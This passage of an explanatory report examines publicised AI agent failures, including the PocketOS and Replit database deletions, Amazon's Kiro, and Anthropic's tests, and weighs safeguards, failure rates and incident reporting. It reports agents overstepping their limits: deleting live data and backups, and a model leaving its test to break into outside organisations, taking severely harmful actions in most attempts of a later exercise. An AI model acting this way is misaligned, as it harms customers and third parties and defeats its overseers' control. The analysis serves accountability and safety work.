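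Early findings did not attribute the Microsoft and FAA failures to AI. Roda reports in *When nobody checks the work* that a change to Microsoft's network had exposed a fault left by an earlier upgrade. Microsoft said that AI agents were not involved, though it had not yet released its full report. At the FAA, a contractor was replacing old cables when a router flooded other routers with traffic. The FAA had expanded an AI planning system nationwide three days earlier, but officials did not link the system to the failure.

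AI played an indirect part in the bank outages. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a senator's office linked those outages, and one at the National Security Agency, to badly applied software patches. Staff were rushing to fix security flaws that AI models had found. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, describes organisations overloading their own systems with updates, although the headline attributes the outages to AI. Both "AI failure" and "human error" would be incomplete descriptions, because people chose how fast to apply the patches and how much to test them, but they did so under pressure and perhaps with faulty recommendations from AI tools.

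### Whether responsibility followed the contracts

| Case | What was missing | Whom the parties blamed | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Narrow credential, delay before deletion, separate backups | Crane: Cursor and Railway. A critic: PocketOS | PocketOS and the rental firms |
| Replit | Separation of test and live data | Replit accepted blame | Lemkin, mostly in time |
| Amazon's Kiro | Correct permissions, second reviewer | Amazon: user error | Users of one service in one region |
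| Anthropic's tests | Isolation from the internet, list of permitted targets | Anthropic: first the set-up, then also its models | The organisations attacked |
| Air Canada | Checks of the chatbot's answers | Air Canada: not itself | Moffatt at first, then Air Canada |

Vendors' terms usually make the user responsible for what an agent does. The users at PocketOS and Replit did have to deal with the damage, roughly as such terms would require, but the companies helped with the repairs. Railway restored the data and changed its product, and Replit's chief executive apologised and took similar steps. Both affected founders had complained publicly on social media, where Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A customer without an audience might have been referred to the terms and given no other help.

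Contracts mattered least when the injured party had not agreed to them. A law firm quoted by PYMNTS points out that agreements between businesses and their vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators". The security company whose database Mythos 5 entered had no part in the arrangement between Anthropic and its testing partner. Moffatt had a contract with Air Canada, but the airline failed to show that its terms covered the chatbot's mistake.

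Internal policy also gave little guidance at Amazon, which was both provider and deployer of the agent. Attributing the failure to "user error" placed responsibility inside the company but did not identify a role, so outsiders cannot tell whether the right person was held responsible.

### Which of the five views would have changed the outcome

Limits would have prevented the most damage. A credential that covered only staging would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's data, and blocking internet access would have kept Anthropic's models inside the test. If Amazon's diagnosis is right, correct permissions would have stopped Kiro too. But these are the failures most likely to make the news, because something was destroyed or broken into. Newspapers don't report on an agent that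 stays within its limit but refunds $150 instead of $100 for months.

Approval might have helped, but less reliably. The PocketOS command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so a reviewer who thought the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it. People presumably approved the patches in the November bank outages. The software executive Amit Shah told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects.

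Better testing would probably have exposed the problem with Mythos 5. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal it because they never included an exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution. When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Air Canada could also have compared its chatbot's answers with its own policy page.

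A better record would have affected who had to answer for the five failures, though it would not have prevented any of them. It could settle the argument over Kiro and show whether anyone at PocketOS approved the command. Moffatt's screenshot helped win the case, and Anthropic could correct its July explanation only because it had kept the transcripts.

Assigning responsibility by role would have helped only if someone had then taken one of these measures. PocketOS could have made one person responsible for its credentials, and that person might have replaced the broad credential. Air Canada could have made one person responsible for keeping the chatbot's answers in line with its policy.

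### Why publicised cases cannot give a failure rate

Newspaper reports are not enough to calculate how often agents fail, because that requires counts of both failures and attempts. Newspapers cover only some failures and almost never mention the millions of tasks that coding agents finish without deleting anything. Companies also have little reason to publicise failures that customers did not notice.

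Even a company with good records has to decide what to count. Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. Its later search covered 481 million transcripts and found seven such runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work. Neither rate gives the chance that an agent will misbehave in a shop.

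Surveys don't rely on the news but have their own problems. In September 2026, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reported that these agents had affected the business or its customers. The article is tagged "Dataiku", which suggests that Dataiku, an AI software company, sponsored the survey. Such a company can benefit from concern about badly managed agents. "Gone rogue" could also mean anything from a deleted database to an odd email, and the firms judged their own incidents.

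The headline figure also counts firms, not runs. Suppose every firm's agent does 10,000 runs a month and one run in 100,000 goes badly wrong. Over a year, the share of firms with at least one such incident would be:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^120,000 ≈ 70%

"Over half of firms" is therefore compatible with agents that almost always work. It is also compatible with agents that fail every day.

### What incident reporting would add

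The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents whose AI-generated summaries of press coverage can repeat the coverage's mistakes. Its entry on PocketOS, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, describes a 30-hour outage with significant data loss. The 30 hours is only how long Crane had waited when he wrote his account, and Railway later recovered the data. The entry on Kiro, OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), repeats the claim that there were at least two AWS outages, which Amazon denies. It also calls Kiro's changes unauthorised, although the newspaper's sources said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make them.

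Reports from the companies involved could supply facts that journalists rarely get. A useful report would include the agent's instructions, the permissions it used, who approved the action, what the log shows, who bore the loss, and how many similar runs had gone well. The public accounts of the PocketOS incident leave out at least the approval and the number of similar runs. The EU AI Act will require reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but an ordinary coding agent would not normally count as a high-risk system.

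Reports should also cover near misses, which would show how often safeguards work. If companies reported that agents had tried to delete live data 40 times and software had blocked 38 of the attempts, others could judge whether that safeguard was worth copying. Companies might be more willing to report near misses if the scheme kept their names confidential.

A high total could still be a sign of good practice, because a company that searches its logs thoroughly will report more incidents than one that keeps poor logs. Causes may also become harder to establish if companies let agents respond first when systems break, as the reliability engineer Hochstein (2026) expects in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. If an agent's repairs make the fault worse, the people who take over will have to separate the original problem from the damage the repairs caused.

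A reporting scheme should therefore collect the facts quickly, while the logs still exist. It should let companies revise their explanation of the cause later, as Anthropic did, but keep the first explanation on record.
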